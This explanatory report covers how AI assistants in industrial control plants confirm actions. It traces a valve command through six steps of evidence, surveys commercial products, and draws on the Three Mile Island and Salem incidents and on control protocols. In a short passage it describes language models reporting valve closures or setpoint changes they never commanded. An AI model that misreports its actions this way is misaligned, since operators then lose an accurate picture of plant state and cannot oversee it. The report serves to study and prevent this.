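# Conversational AI assistants in industrial control: confirming actions and verifying plant state

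## Control-room assistants and the steps between a command and its effect

Conversational assistants for industrial plants are programs that answer an operator's questions about equipment in ordinary language. Some can also carry out instructions. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant wants to stop raw material from flowing into a tank. The operator types "close valve V-101", naming the valve on the tank's feed line, and a few seconds later the assistant replies "done". That reply could be based on a flow reading of zero, a message that the control system received a command, or only the operator's own instruction, and the operator would see the same word in each case.

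### How a control system moves a valve

Operators of large plants usually run the equipment from a control room. Screens show them flows, pressures, temperatures, levels and valve positions, and they act by changing values on those screens. Industrial computers called controllers connect the screens to the plant by reading instruments and driving equipment. A single machine may need only one programmable logic controller (PLC). Refineries and power stations more often use a distributed control system (DCS), in which many controllers, each near its own equipment, share a network.

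An actuator converts a signal into movement. The actuator on V-101 is an electric motor that turns the valve's stem. Sensors convert physical quantities into signals, and V-101 has a small switch that closes when the stem reaches the fully shut position, as well as a flow meter on the pipe downstream. Some real valves have neither sensor.

*PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents with access to a PLC can cause lasting physical effects, describes the PLC's control loop. In each scan, the PLC reads the sensor values, runs the control logic using those readings, the operator's settings and its stored values, and sends new commands to the actuators. The physical process responds, and the PLC reads the result in the next scan.

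Some instructions name a valve position, such as "shut". Others give a setpoint, a target value that the controller must hold by adjusting the valve. The controller's mode determines which kind takes effect. *Systems, methods, and apparatus to augment process control with virtual assistant* (Ong and Nixon, 2021) explains that in automatic mode the controller calculates its output from the setpoint and the measured value, while in manual mode the operator sends the output directly to the actuator. A request to stop the feed could therefore become a flow setpoint of zero or a direct command to V-101.

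The control logic may also contain interlocks, rules that block an action while a specified condition makes it unsafe. An interlock might keep V-101 open while the feed pump runs, because pumping against a shut line can overheat the pump.

### How a language model acts through tool calls

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot operate a valve directly. To let it act, engineers surround it with ordinary software, often called a runner, and give it descriptions of the tools it may use, such as one that reads the flow in the feed line or one that writes a command to a valve. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its values, the runner checks the request and carries it out. The runner then adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital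 Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes for production equipment that work this way. In these prototypes, software converts the model's text into structured formats that other programs can execute, and a digital twin, a synchronised digital model of the equipment, supplies current readings and the functions that the model may call.

The model generates the message the operator reads by the same process as the tool call, and nothing forces the two to agree. It can write "V-101 is now closed" after a tool call that failed, or without making one. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a model on a real air-handling plant that reported setpoint changes it had never commanded.

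The tools connected to an assistant determine what it can do to a plant. Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Inductive Automation (2025), the maker of the plant software Ignition, describes as a standardised bridge between AI systems and real-world applications and data. The company's first trial version of an MCP module for Ignition, announced in *MCP Module Early Access*, contains no tools of its own, so each user has to define them. If a plant's engineers define only tools that read values, the assistant cannot close V-101, and a reply of "done" to the operator's request would be false.

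### Six steps from the request to the process

There are six steps between the operator's instruction and the flow stopping in the feed line. The assistant's message is truthful if it claims nothing beyond the last step for which there is evidence.

1. Request understood. The assistant has turned the sentence into an action and a target, and can truthfully reply "You want V-101, the feed valve, closed." Nothing has gone to the plant, and the interpretation may be wrong. In the design that Ong and Nixon patented, software splits a request into pieces, compares them with terms it recognises, and puts a clarifying question to the operator when the comparison fails. Such a check catches a valve that does not exist. It does not catch an operator who says V-107 and means V-101, if the plant has a V-107.

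2. Command sent. The runner has executed the tool call and a message has left for the controller. "I sent the close command for V-101 at 14:02" is now true. The network may still lose the message, or the message may carry the wrong address. One PLC may store a pump command under a name and another under a register number, as *PLCBench* points out, so somebody has to maintain the list that links "V-101" to the right place in the right controller. An error in that list sends a well-formed command to a different valve.

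3. Command accepted by the controller. The controller returns an acknowledgement, and the honest wording is "The controller accepted the close command." This reply usually comes back in a fraction of a second, which makes it a tempting place to stop. It shows only that the controller received a valid request. An interlock may still hold the motor off, or the control logic may overwrite the new value on its next scan. *PLCBench* treats the two kinds of evidence separately for this reason: it records the exchange with the controller apart from the measured behaviour of the process.

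4. Actuator energised. The logic has switched on the output that feeds the closing motor. From the controller's own data the most that anyone can say is "The output to V-101's closing motor is on." Whether current reaches the motor is a separate matter, since a fuse may have blown or a wire come loose, and only a measurement at the motor would settle it. A motor with power can also strain against a seized stem.

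5. Device moved. The switch at the end of the valve's travel closes: "The position switch shows V-101 fully shut." For the first time the evidence comes from the valve itself. It is still evidence from a switch, which can stick or slip out of adjustment, and a worn valve can leak even when the stem has gone as far as it will go.

6. Process responded. "Flow in the feed line fell from 20 cubic metres an hour to zero within 15 seconds of the close command." This is the effect the operator asked for. The reading does not establish the cause, because a stopped pump or a dead flow meter would produce the same zero. Together with the position switch it makes a much stronger case than either signal alone.

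Evidence that a late step has happened is also good, though imperfect, evidence that the earlier ones have, but an accepted command is only weak evidence about the flow. The first three steps may take a second or two in total, while a large valve can need a minute to travel and a tank level even longer to respond. An assistant that answers at the pace of conversation will therefore often answer before anyone could know the outcome of steps five and six.

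Setpoints add more steps between the command and its effect. In one of Ong and Nixon's examples, the operator asks for a flow of two barrels a minute. The assistant sends that figure to a first controller, which calculates a valve position and passes it to a second controller, which opens the valve. An acknowledgement from the first controller would come before the second had received anything. The first controller then checks whether the flow has reached the requested rate, and the assistant can announce that it has and give the valve's position. That announcement is part of step six, which the patent leaves optional.

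### What assistants do in plants in late 2026

Two large makers of control systems, Honeywell and Emerson, sell assistants that mainly advise. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant went on general sale in March 2026 and runs with its Experion PKS control system. According to Honeywell (2026), the assistant uses language models to analyse knowledge collected at the site and warns operators of approaching problems. The 2025 brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* lists help with alarms, a timeline of scheduled and predicted events, and digital work instructions. An expert or senior operator has to approve each analysis and recommendation before the operator at the panel sees it. Honeywell claims that in pilots, whose participants included Chevron and TotalEnergies, the predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have occurred. It publishes no rate of false warnings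 with that figure, so the lead time is a poor guide to how far an operator should trust a given warning.

The product has come close to acting before. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), a trade magazine report from a Honeywell conference, describes a conversational agent for questions and, alongside it, likely remedies that the operator could start with one click. The operator decides and software sends the command, so any step from the second onwards can fail in the usual ways.

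Emerson keeps its assistant, Ovation Virtual Advisor, further from the equipment. Used in power stations and waterworks, it answers questions in ordinary language, guides troubleshooting and monitors the health of the control system. The examples in Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) include processor load, memory and disk space on controllers and workstations. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* states that the AI does not control the process directly and that conventional control logic still does so. Users remain responsible for checking the assistant's answers, according to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*.

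The company's newer products keep to the same division. In July Emerson (2026) introduced five Ovation AI Agents that monitor the plant in the background and recommend actions. One agent can identify why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled and suggest a remedy to the operator. On 1 December Emerson (2026) announced agent functions for its AspenTech software that carry out tasks at a user's direction. These tasks are in process simulation and refinery planning, where a mistake changes a model or a plan but does not move a valve.

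When an assistant is purely advisory, the operator closes V-101 on the ordinary control screen but may still ask the assistant whether it is shut. A confident "yes" based only on the command would mislead the operator just as "done" would.

Honeywell has also moved towards automated action with Experion Cognition, which adds automated decisions to the Operations Assistant. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June and planned to sell it from the third quarter. Honeywell's people describe its independence differently. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), Graeme Laycock, the company's user experience director, says that the platform makes changes the user has approved, and that users can pause it and review what it is about to do. Colin Hams, who manages the offering, presented it as capable of closed-loop action, meaning that it can read the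 plant and change something without waiting for a person. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article supplied by Honeywell, reports that in a pilot at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi an agent found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Perhaps operators approve some kinds of action in advance and others as they arise, which would reconcile the three accounts.

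Hams describes the language model's role more clearly in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). A small language model converts the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and the plant's experts verify each one before operators can use it. The model does not make up responses while the plant is running. That greatly reduces the risk of an improvised command, but an approved command can still fail at steps three to six, and none of these accounts explains how the platform verifies that a correction worked. In one of Hams's examples, the platform can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. No valve moves, but the controller and anyone who later uses that value to check the plant are then relying on an estimate.

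TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations, from the German machine-controller maker Beckhoff, comes closer to the V-101 conversation. It takes tasks in ordinary language and responds with recommendations, diagnostics or what Beckhoff calls "direct system commands". Beckhoff's *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025) showcases an industrial robot that takes spoken instructions through MCP and plays chess. Mistakes are easier to notice with a robot arm on a stand, where a wrong move is visible at once, than with a refinery valve that may be hundreds of metres from the person who gave the order. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, for buildings and industrial sites, offers manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes with an operator override, according to Trend's October 2026 news report *Honeywell launches Forge Cognition AI platform for building management*. Its pilot sites include a hotel,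 a shopping mall and a university.

Assistants that take a free-form request and write directly to process equipment are therefore still found mostly in research systems such as Xia's and in a patent by Ong and Nixon. The patent, which belongs to Fisher-Rosemount, an Emerson company, explicitly covers a spoken command to open or close a valve. Commercial products are moving toward this capability in several ways, with differing limits on what the software may write. An operator who reads "done" from such an assistant needs to know when that report might not match the state of the plant, and who or what would detect the mismatch.

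## Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command and not the valve

Operators mistook commands for their effects long before they could type instructions to an AI assistant. The best-documented case is the accident on 28 March 1979 at the second unit of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve that should have closed stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, as it would have if the valve had closed, and the crew ran the plant for more than two hours believing that it had. Two weeks after the accident, the US president set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny of Dartmouth College. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions, so the record covers what the crew believed as well as what the equipment did.

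### The relief valve and its light

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. The pressure keeps the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser regulates that pressure, and operators use its water level to judge how much water the whole system holds. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opens when the pressure climbs too high, letting steam and water out through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building. A second valve on the same line, the block valve, lets operators close the line by hand if the relief valve fails to close.

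The relief valve is pilot-operated. Electric power opens a small pilot valve, and the reactor's pressure then opens the main valve. To close it, the control system cuts the power, and the main valve should return to its seat.

The light on the panel went out when that power went off, whether or not the main valve then closed. The inquiry found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Of the six steps from an instruction to its effect, the light gave evidence of step four, the state of the electrical output, but the crew read it as evidence of step five, movement of the device.

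### How the coolant escaped

The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power. The reactor's water lost its main way of shedding heat, so it warmed and expanded. Pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. Radioactive decay kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent of what fission had released.

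Pressure then fell, reaching 2,205 pounds per square inch at 13 seconds, the point at which the relief valve should have closed. The light showed that power to the valve had gone off, but the valve stayed open.

At first the plant's automatic protection coped with the leak. Two minutes in, it started two high-pressure injection pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons (3.8 cubic metres) of water a minute into the system. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The level in the pressuriser was rising fast, and he took this to mean that the system had too much water.

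In fact the system was emptying. As pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, where the gauge measured a high level. The crew responded by draining more water through another line. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons (about 120 cubic metres), over a third of the system's capacity, left through the relief valve and that drain line.

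The operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then the top of the core was out of the water. The inquiry estimated that the metal tubing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The commissioners expected a negligible effect on physical health but put the cost at more than a billion dollars.

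### The evidence against the light

The crew had plenty of other signs. The table sets out the main ones and what the operators did about them.

| Evidence | When | The crew's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling while the pressuriser level rose | From the first minutes | Trusted the level and cut back injection |
| High temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve | During the first two hours | Put it down to an old leak and leftover heat |
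| Alarm for high water in the containment building's sump, then more than 6 feet (1.8 metres) of water there | From 4:11 | Stopped the sump pumps, in case the water was radioactive |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Around 4:20 | Turned on cooling equipment and fans |
| Severe vibration in the main coolant pumps, which were pumping steam along with water | Shortly after 5:00 | Shut the pumps down to protect them |

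Each response made some sense as an answer to a separate problem. An open relief valve would have explained all of these signs, but the crew believed they had already ruled it out.

The drain pipe's temperature was the most specific clue, because the pipe carries whatever the relief valve lets through. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve. Another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. But the pipe had already been hot for some time, because the relief valve or one near it leaked slightly. Zewe testified that he had seen about 198°F in earlier logs and remembered some readings just over 200°F. The pipe had therefore been running well above the 130°F limit and occasionally above 200°F, and the crew had learned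 to discount the reading.

Zewe also expected the pipe to be hot, and to take some time to cool, because the valve had opened for a few seconds. That was reasonable in the first minutes, but the crew could have tested it by checking whether the temperature fell from one reading to the next, since an open valve would have kept the pipe hot.

Operators can confirm a reading without being able to explain it, as happened with the sump. Someone in the auxiliary building telephoned Frederick to report more than 6 feet of water. He queried the control room computer, which gave the same figure, but he had no idea where the water came from. The crew were hardly complacent in the sense of failing to look, since they examined a good deal of the evidence, but they interpreted it in the belief that the valve was shut.

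The control room made it harder for operators to connect the signs. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, some instruments went off their scales, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than two hours behind. The panel displayed pressure and temperature separately and did not directly indicate that the two together meant boiling.

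It is also unclear whether anyone had diagnosed the leak by the time it ended. On a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. George Kunder, who was in charge of technical support, did not know and had someone find out. Rogers soon heard that the valve "was shut", which could mean that the messenger had found it closed or that somebody had just closed it. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

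### How much the light explains

The misleading light partly explains why the core melted. The inquiry found that the crew relied on it, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. A correct indication would have come early enough to matter, since the first evidence of ruptured fuel rods dates from about 6 a.m., almost two hours after the valve stuck open.

But the crew could have saved the core without knowing that the relief valve was stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the injection pumps would have prevented core damage if the operators had not throttled them. They throttled the pumps because of the level gauge and their training. Instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. The gauge gave the true level in the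 pressuriser, but the crew wrongly inferred from it how much water was around the core.

A similar failure had occurred eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 its relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose and the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with injection, apparently because of the rising level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the event had no serious consequences. They also had more margin because the reactor was at only 9 percent power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote afterwards that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

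Davis-Besse is evidence that the light doesn't fully explain the accident at Three Mile Island. A different crew made the same mistake about injection there, although operators isolated the valve in time. The event also supports the claim that isolating the valve early limits the harm, but because the reactor was at low power, it is impossible to say how much isolating the valve after 20 minutes contributed to the good outcome.

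The lesson never reached Three Mile Island. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions about injection. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, raised related concerns, but none of these warnings led to a notice to the plants. The President's Commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and that the company had not told its customers. An operator who knew of those nine cases would have had good reason to doubt that a valve had closed just because its power was off.

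The plant's written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve also did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions the crew faced that morning, and the training did not cover accidents in which two systems fail independently. Even with an accurate light, the operators would have had to work out for themselves much of what an open valve meant.

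In the same accident, the crew also missed accurate lights. Fourteen seconds in, an operator noted that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but closed valves on both supply lines kept the water from reaching the generators. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Faust found and opened the valves about eight minutes into the accident. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion. Warning lights were also a poor way to get attention in that control room. A shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit there.

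The commissioners accepted that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left emergency cooling on. But they rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause, because many deficiencies in training, procedures and control room design had led the operators to act as they did. The light probably explains much of why the leak lasted so long, while the training and the level gauge explain why the crew held back the water that would have replaced what leaked out.

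### What the regulator changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued on 14 April, within weeks of the accident, required each plant with Westinghouse reactors to write procedures naming the indications that reveal an open relief valve. Its examples were the temperature of the discharge pipe, the valve's position indication, and the temperature or pressure of the tank that receives the discharge. If pressure fell below the point at which the relief valve should close automatically and the valve stayed open, operators were to close the block valve by hand.

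The bulletin also directed plants to instruct their staff not to base operating decisions on a single indication, particularly pressuriser level, when another was available to confirm it. It set conditions that the reactor had to meet before anyone could turn off injection that had started automatically on low pressure. These instructions addressed the mistake that had caused most of the damage.

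A named list of signs saves the operator from working out, during an emergency, which readings bear on the valve. But a listed sign can lose its value, as at Three Mile Island, where a tolerated leak had made the procedures' temperature limits for the drain pipe useless as a warning. For V-101, a flow meter that normally reads slightly above zero with the valve shut would cause the same problem, since operators would learn to ignore a small flow and might then miss a real one.

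In July 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* set out 23 requirements for prompt adoption. One was direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves at both main types of American reactor. This would give the control room evidence from the valve itself, although a position sensor can also fail. The task force also called for performance tests of the valves and for instruments to detect inadequate core cooling, which the Three Mile Island crew had tried to judge from the pressuriser level. Another requirement was to show the emergency water flow to the steam generators, so that operators could see whether water was arriving as well as whether the pumps were running.

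## How control systems detect that equipment did not obey

Engineers had ways to detect a valve that failed to respond long before language models were used in industrial control. Some methods rely on the messages that controllers return over the network, and others on switches, timers and instruments near the equipment. An assistant's software can use the same evidence to check whether V-101 has closed, provided its developers know what each signal indicates.

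### What the reply to a command covers

Software usually reaches a controller through a communication protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. OPC UA is a protocol used in many industries. To change a value, a program sends a write request to an OPC UA server, which may run on the controller or on a separate computer. According to the OPC Foundation's specification, the server responds only after it has written the value to the data source, such as a device, or has determined that it cannot. If it can verify the write, it returns an unconditional success.

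For V-101, the data source would be a place in the controller's memory that holds the command to close. A successful write is therefore evidence that the controller accepted the command, which is step three. The specification describes the write service in terms of values and data sources and does not mention movement, so the server would return the same success if the fuse for V-101's motor had blown.

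Sometimes the server cannot verify even the write, because it passes the value to an intermediate system and gets no confirmation that the data source received it. The OPC Foundation provides a separate code for this, Good_CompletesAsynchronously, which counts as a success. A program that tests only for success or failure will therefore treat an unverified write as a verified one. On the support forum of Prosys, which supplies OPC UA software, Mike (2018), in *how obtain return false good completesasynchronously of function writeattribute*, asked how to make a server return the code. Another member, Heikki Tahvanainen, replied that it was not widely used in practice and that Mike would probably have to build his own test server. This is only one forum answer, but if it is right, a plain success code from a server that sits in front of another system may not mean that the data source received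 the value.

Putting several writes in one request carries a further risk, because OPC UA does not define the order in which a server processes them, and some may succeed while others fail. Closing V-101 by direct command, for example, might take two writes, one to put the valve in manual mode and one to command it shut. If the server processes the close command while the valve is still in automatic mode, the control logic may overwrite it on the next scan. A program that needs a fixed order has to send separate requests, and it is also responsible for undoing a half-finished change.

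Control centres for electricity grids operate switches remotely, using protocols that can return several messages for one command. In IEC 60870-5-104, the station that receives a command can send an activation confirmation and later an activation termination. Svenska kraftnät's *Protocol Implementation Document IEC 60870-5-104 Ed.2* (2022), the Swedish grid operator's rules for using the protocol, defines a positive confirmation to mean only that the address is correct, that it belongs to something the control centre may operate, and that the interlocks allow the command. An OPC UA write establishes less, since a controller can store a value that an interlock then blocks.

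The termination message is easier to misread. Under the Swedish rules for two-stage commands, the control centre first selects a switch and then orders it to operate. The station sends the termination when it has successfully completed its command procedure. The equipment should then change state, and once it has, the station reports the new state in a separate message. A program that stops reading messages at the termination will therefore miss the report of the switch's new position.

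A missing reply can also mean that the command arrived too late. The station compares the time stamp on each command with its own clock, and it neither carries out nor confirms a command more than 30 seconds old (the default limit). But a confirmation can also get lost on the way back, so a program that receives no reply should check the equipment before it sends the command again.

*Description and analysis of IEC* (2017), a report from Brno University of Technology, presents recorded traffic in which a command is followed by a confirmation, a termination and a new status. In one exchange, the control station orders a two-position object on. The outstation confirms the command, sends the termination, then reports the object's status as off. The report does not discuss the mismatch, which could be a quirk of the test equipment or a labelling mistake. In either case, software that took the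 termination as proof that the object had switched on would have recorded a success.

The Brno report also says that the positive or negative mark on a confirmation shows whether the station executed the command. The Swedish interpretation is safer, and ABB's protective relay manual, *REX615 IEC 60870-5-104*, supports it. The manual explains that many objects in the relay, such as resets, respond only to an "on" command. If a client sends "off", the relay usually returns a positive acknowledgement without performing the reset.

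IEC 61850, a standard for equipment in electrical substations, offers a choice between "normal" and "enhanced" security for commands. With enhanced security, the device sends a command termination message after the operation that indicates whether the control was successful, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. Normal security has no such message. Enhanced security has nothing to do with cyber security, as NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) points out. A separate option, select-before-operate, requires a client to reserve a switch before commanding it. Any other client that tries to control the switch in the meantime gets a negative response, as Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* explains. Reservation prevents conflicting commands but does not show that the switch moved.

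ABB's *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC* gives the sequence for a successful close command with both options in use. The relay acknowledges the operate command and reports the switch's position as 00 (between open and closed). It sends the termination only after reporting the position as 10 (closed).

A termination in this sequence is evidence that the device moved, which is step five. Under Svenska kraftnät's rules, a message with almost the same name can arrive before the equipment has reached its new state. The REX615 relay stores its data in IEC 61850 form and translates it for clients that use IEC 60870-5-104, so an engineer may find both conventions in one cabinet. Whoever connects an assistant to such equipment has to find out what a termination means there before setting the assistant to say "done" when one arrives.

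### Position switches, time limits and alarms

Even the enhanced report is limited by the sensor that supplies the position. V-101 has a switch only at the shut end of its travel, so when that switch is open, the valve could be anywhere from wide open to nearly shut. Many valves have a second switch at the open end. If neither switch is closed, the valve is in between. If both are closed, a switch or its wiring has failed, because the valve can't be open and shut at once.

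Valves take time to move, so for a while after every command the switch will not show the commanded position. Engineers therefore measure how long a healthy valve takes and add a margin to get a travel-time limit. If the margin is too small, stiff grease on a cold morning will set off the alarm and operators will learn to ignore it, but too large a margin delays detection of a stuck valve. Manufacturers build such timers into equipment. ABB's *REC601/603 Technical Manual* lists travel-time monitoring for disconnectors, the switches that isolate a length of power line. For equipment that moves in steps, Svenska kraftnät's stations report that it is between positions only if the movement is still unfinished after 10 seconds.

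A disagreement alarm combines the command, the switch and the timer. For V-101, the rule might raise an alarm if the last command was "close", 12 seconds have passed and the switch does not show the valve shut. The rule should stay active after the valve has closed, to catch a valve that later drifts open. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island could not have supported this kind of alarm because it followed the command rather than the valve's position.

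The alarm shows only that the command and the switch do not match. The valve may have seized, or it may have shut normally while a broken wire kept the switch's signal from reaching the controller. To find out which, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come through the switch.

Independent evidence that a valve has closed usually comes from the process. When feed valve V-101 shuts, flow through the feed line should stop, pressure upstream should rise if the pump is still running, and the tank should stop filling. Separate instruments measure these changes, so a broken position switch on the valve does not affect the readings. But the readings respond more slowly than the switch, and the changes can have other causes. Operators also need readings from before the command, because zero flow does not show that the valve closed if the flow was already zero.

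Process readings that look current may be out of date. In ABB's REX615, engineers should check that the relay reports changes in each measured value. If that reporting is disabled, the software that implements IEC 60870-5-104 polls for changes, which the manual describes as slow. A client might then read an old value just after a command and find no change, even though the process had already responded.

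### A timeline for V-101

Suppose 20 cubic metres an hour are flowing through the feed line when the operator asks for V-101 to close. The times below are invented.

- At 0 seconds the runner sends the close command.
- At 0.2 seconds the controller accepts it and returns an acknowledgement. The motor starts.
- By 12 seconds the switch should show the valve fully shut. A healthy V-101 takes about 10.
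- By 60 seconds the flow should read near zero. It normally gets there in about 15 seconds, and the longer limit allows for a slow meter and for liquid still draining through the pipe.

The acknowledgement at 0.2 seconds would be the same whether or not the valve worked. The table shows what the other two signals would read after various faults, each occurring alone.

| What happened | Switch at 12 s | Flow at 60 s |
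|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | Shut | Near zero |
| The valve seized and did not move | Not shut | 20 |
| The stem broke between the switch and the part that blocks the pipe | Shut | 20 |
| The flow meter froze at its last reading; the valve closed | Shut | 20 |
| The switch stuck in its "not shut" state; the valve closed | Not shut | Near zero |
| The switch stuck in its "shut" state; the valve closed | Shut | Near zero |

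When the valve seizes, both signals show the failure and the disagreement alarm goes off at 12 seconds. A broken stem is worse. The motor turns the upper piece, which reaches the end of its travel and closes the switch on time, while the lower piece leaves the pipe open. An assistant that relied on the switch would tell the operator at 12 seconds that V-101 was shut, and nothing would contradict it until someone looked at the flow. (If the stem broke above the switch, the switch would not close and the alarm would go off.)

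A frozen flow meter produces the same pair of readings as the broken stem. If the meter is frozen, the flow has stopped as the operator asked, but if the stem is broken, raw material is still entering the tank. Watching those readings for longer won't distinguish the two faults, but checking the tank level will. If material is still entering at 20 cubic metres an hour, the level in a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and a closed outlet rises about 3 centimetres a minute, so an ordinary level gauge should show within several minutes which fault has occurred. The meter's signal may give a quicker hint, because a live flow reading usually wavers a little, whereas a frozen one often repeats the same figure.

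If the switch is stuck in its "not shut" state, the alarm goes off even though the valve has closed. An operator who sees the flow fall to zero has good reason to suspect the switch, but a pump that tripped during those seconds would also explain the readings, so the pump's status is worth checking.

A switch stuck in its "shut" state is harder to notice because its final reading matches that of a healthy valve. The fault is visible before the command, when the switch shows V-101 shut while 20 cubic metres an hour flow through it. A check of the final reading alone misses this. A better check requires the switch to show "not shut" before the command and then to change after a delay that the motor could plausibly have needed.

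The table does not apply when there are two faults. If the switch is stuck on "shut" and the flow meter is frozen at zero, the screen will show a closed valve and no flow whatever V-101 does. Two independent faults rarely occur at the same moment, but one can go undetected for days until a second occurs.

### Salem: eight days with a wrong switch

A fault of this kind lasted eight days at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey in August 1983. *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (Trager, 1984), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviews it and four similar events at American reactors. All five involved auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators with water when the main pumps stop. The Salem pump runs on steam, and a trip valve can cut off its supply. Once tripped, the valve stays shut until someone resets its latch.

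On 3 August, staff maintained and tested the pump at Salem's first unit. Someone in the control room apparently pressed "trip" instead of "stop" when taking the pump out of service, and nobody latched the valve properly afterwards. A limit switch, which detects the end of a valve's travel, should have lit the "trip" indication in the control room, but it was out of adjustment. On 11 August, low water in a steam generator triggered the signal to start the pump, but the pump did not start.

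The plant's operating rules allowed the pump to be out of service for three days. The electric pumps were still available, and Trager judged all five events to be of minor safety significance.

Salem's control room had an indication for "tripped" but none for "latched", so operators had to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the pump was ready. A dead switch would therefore look the same as a healthy valve. A switch that closes only when the valve is latched would be safer, because if it went out of adjustment, the panel would stop showing the valve as ready and someone would have a reason to investigate. V-101's switch has the same advantage when the command is to close, since most of its failures would make the valve appear open.

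The company asked for an indication of the latched state and had staff inspect the valve daily until that indication was in place. Nine months after the event, the change was still unfinished.

On 5 October 1983, an operator at Salem's second unit turned the handwheel on the same type of pump to reset the trip valve after a test but didn't turn it back, leaving the valve tripped. This time the indicator worked, and a control room operator noticed the light an hour later. The difference between an hour and eight days at one station is what one would expect if the indication mattered, but two events are too few to measure the value of a working switch, and the operator also had to notice the light.

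At the Ginna plant in New York State, a red panel light falsely showed a steam valve as open and latched. Someone working nearby had probably knocked the valve's trip lever on 28 December 1983. Insulation debris in the valve's linkage kept it from moving far enough to operate the limit switch, so the red light stayed on. The panel had a separate green light for "closed", but the same switch controlled both lights. An operator on a routine walk-through found the problem by looking at the valve itself, which had a clear position indicator.

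Ginna's lights show that more indications on a screen do not necessarily provide a better check on one another. If an assistant reads V-101's position from the control screen and then from the plant's historical database, both readings may come from the same switch. The flow meter is a better second source because it has its own sensor and measures flow rather than position.

The remaining events were at Sequoyah in Tennessee and San Onofre in California. At Sequoyah, an operator had to hold a switch for 10 seconds to relatch the valve but apparently let go too early, and nothing in the control room showed that the reset had failed. At San Onofre, the instrument that should have signalled the trip worked only intermittently, and the pump had passed a test about a day before it failed to start.

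The remedies in Trager's report relied heavily on in-person checks. Sequoyah's operators added the valve to a list that staff check once per shift, put up a large illustrated sign beside it and required someone to inspect it after each trip. They did not install an indicator in the control room, where some people thought there were already too many. Trager considered these measures adequate. However, an inspection once a shift can leave a wrong state undetected for hours, which would be too long for a filling tank.

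### Control programs that do not wait for evidence

Feedback helps only if the control program uses it. Language models now write these programs in addition to talking to operators, and *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tests how well they work. In the test, a model writes a PLC program from a written specification, and the program then runs against a simulated plant. The findings measure how often a program that looks acceptable fails to bring about the physical result. They do not measure how often an assistant would falsely say "done", because the test involves no operator or conversation.

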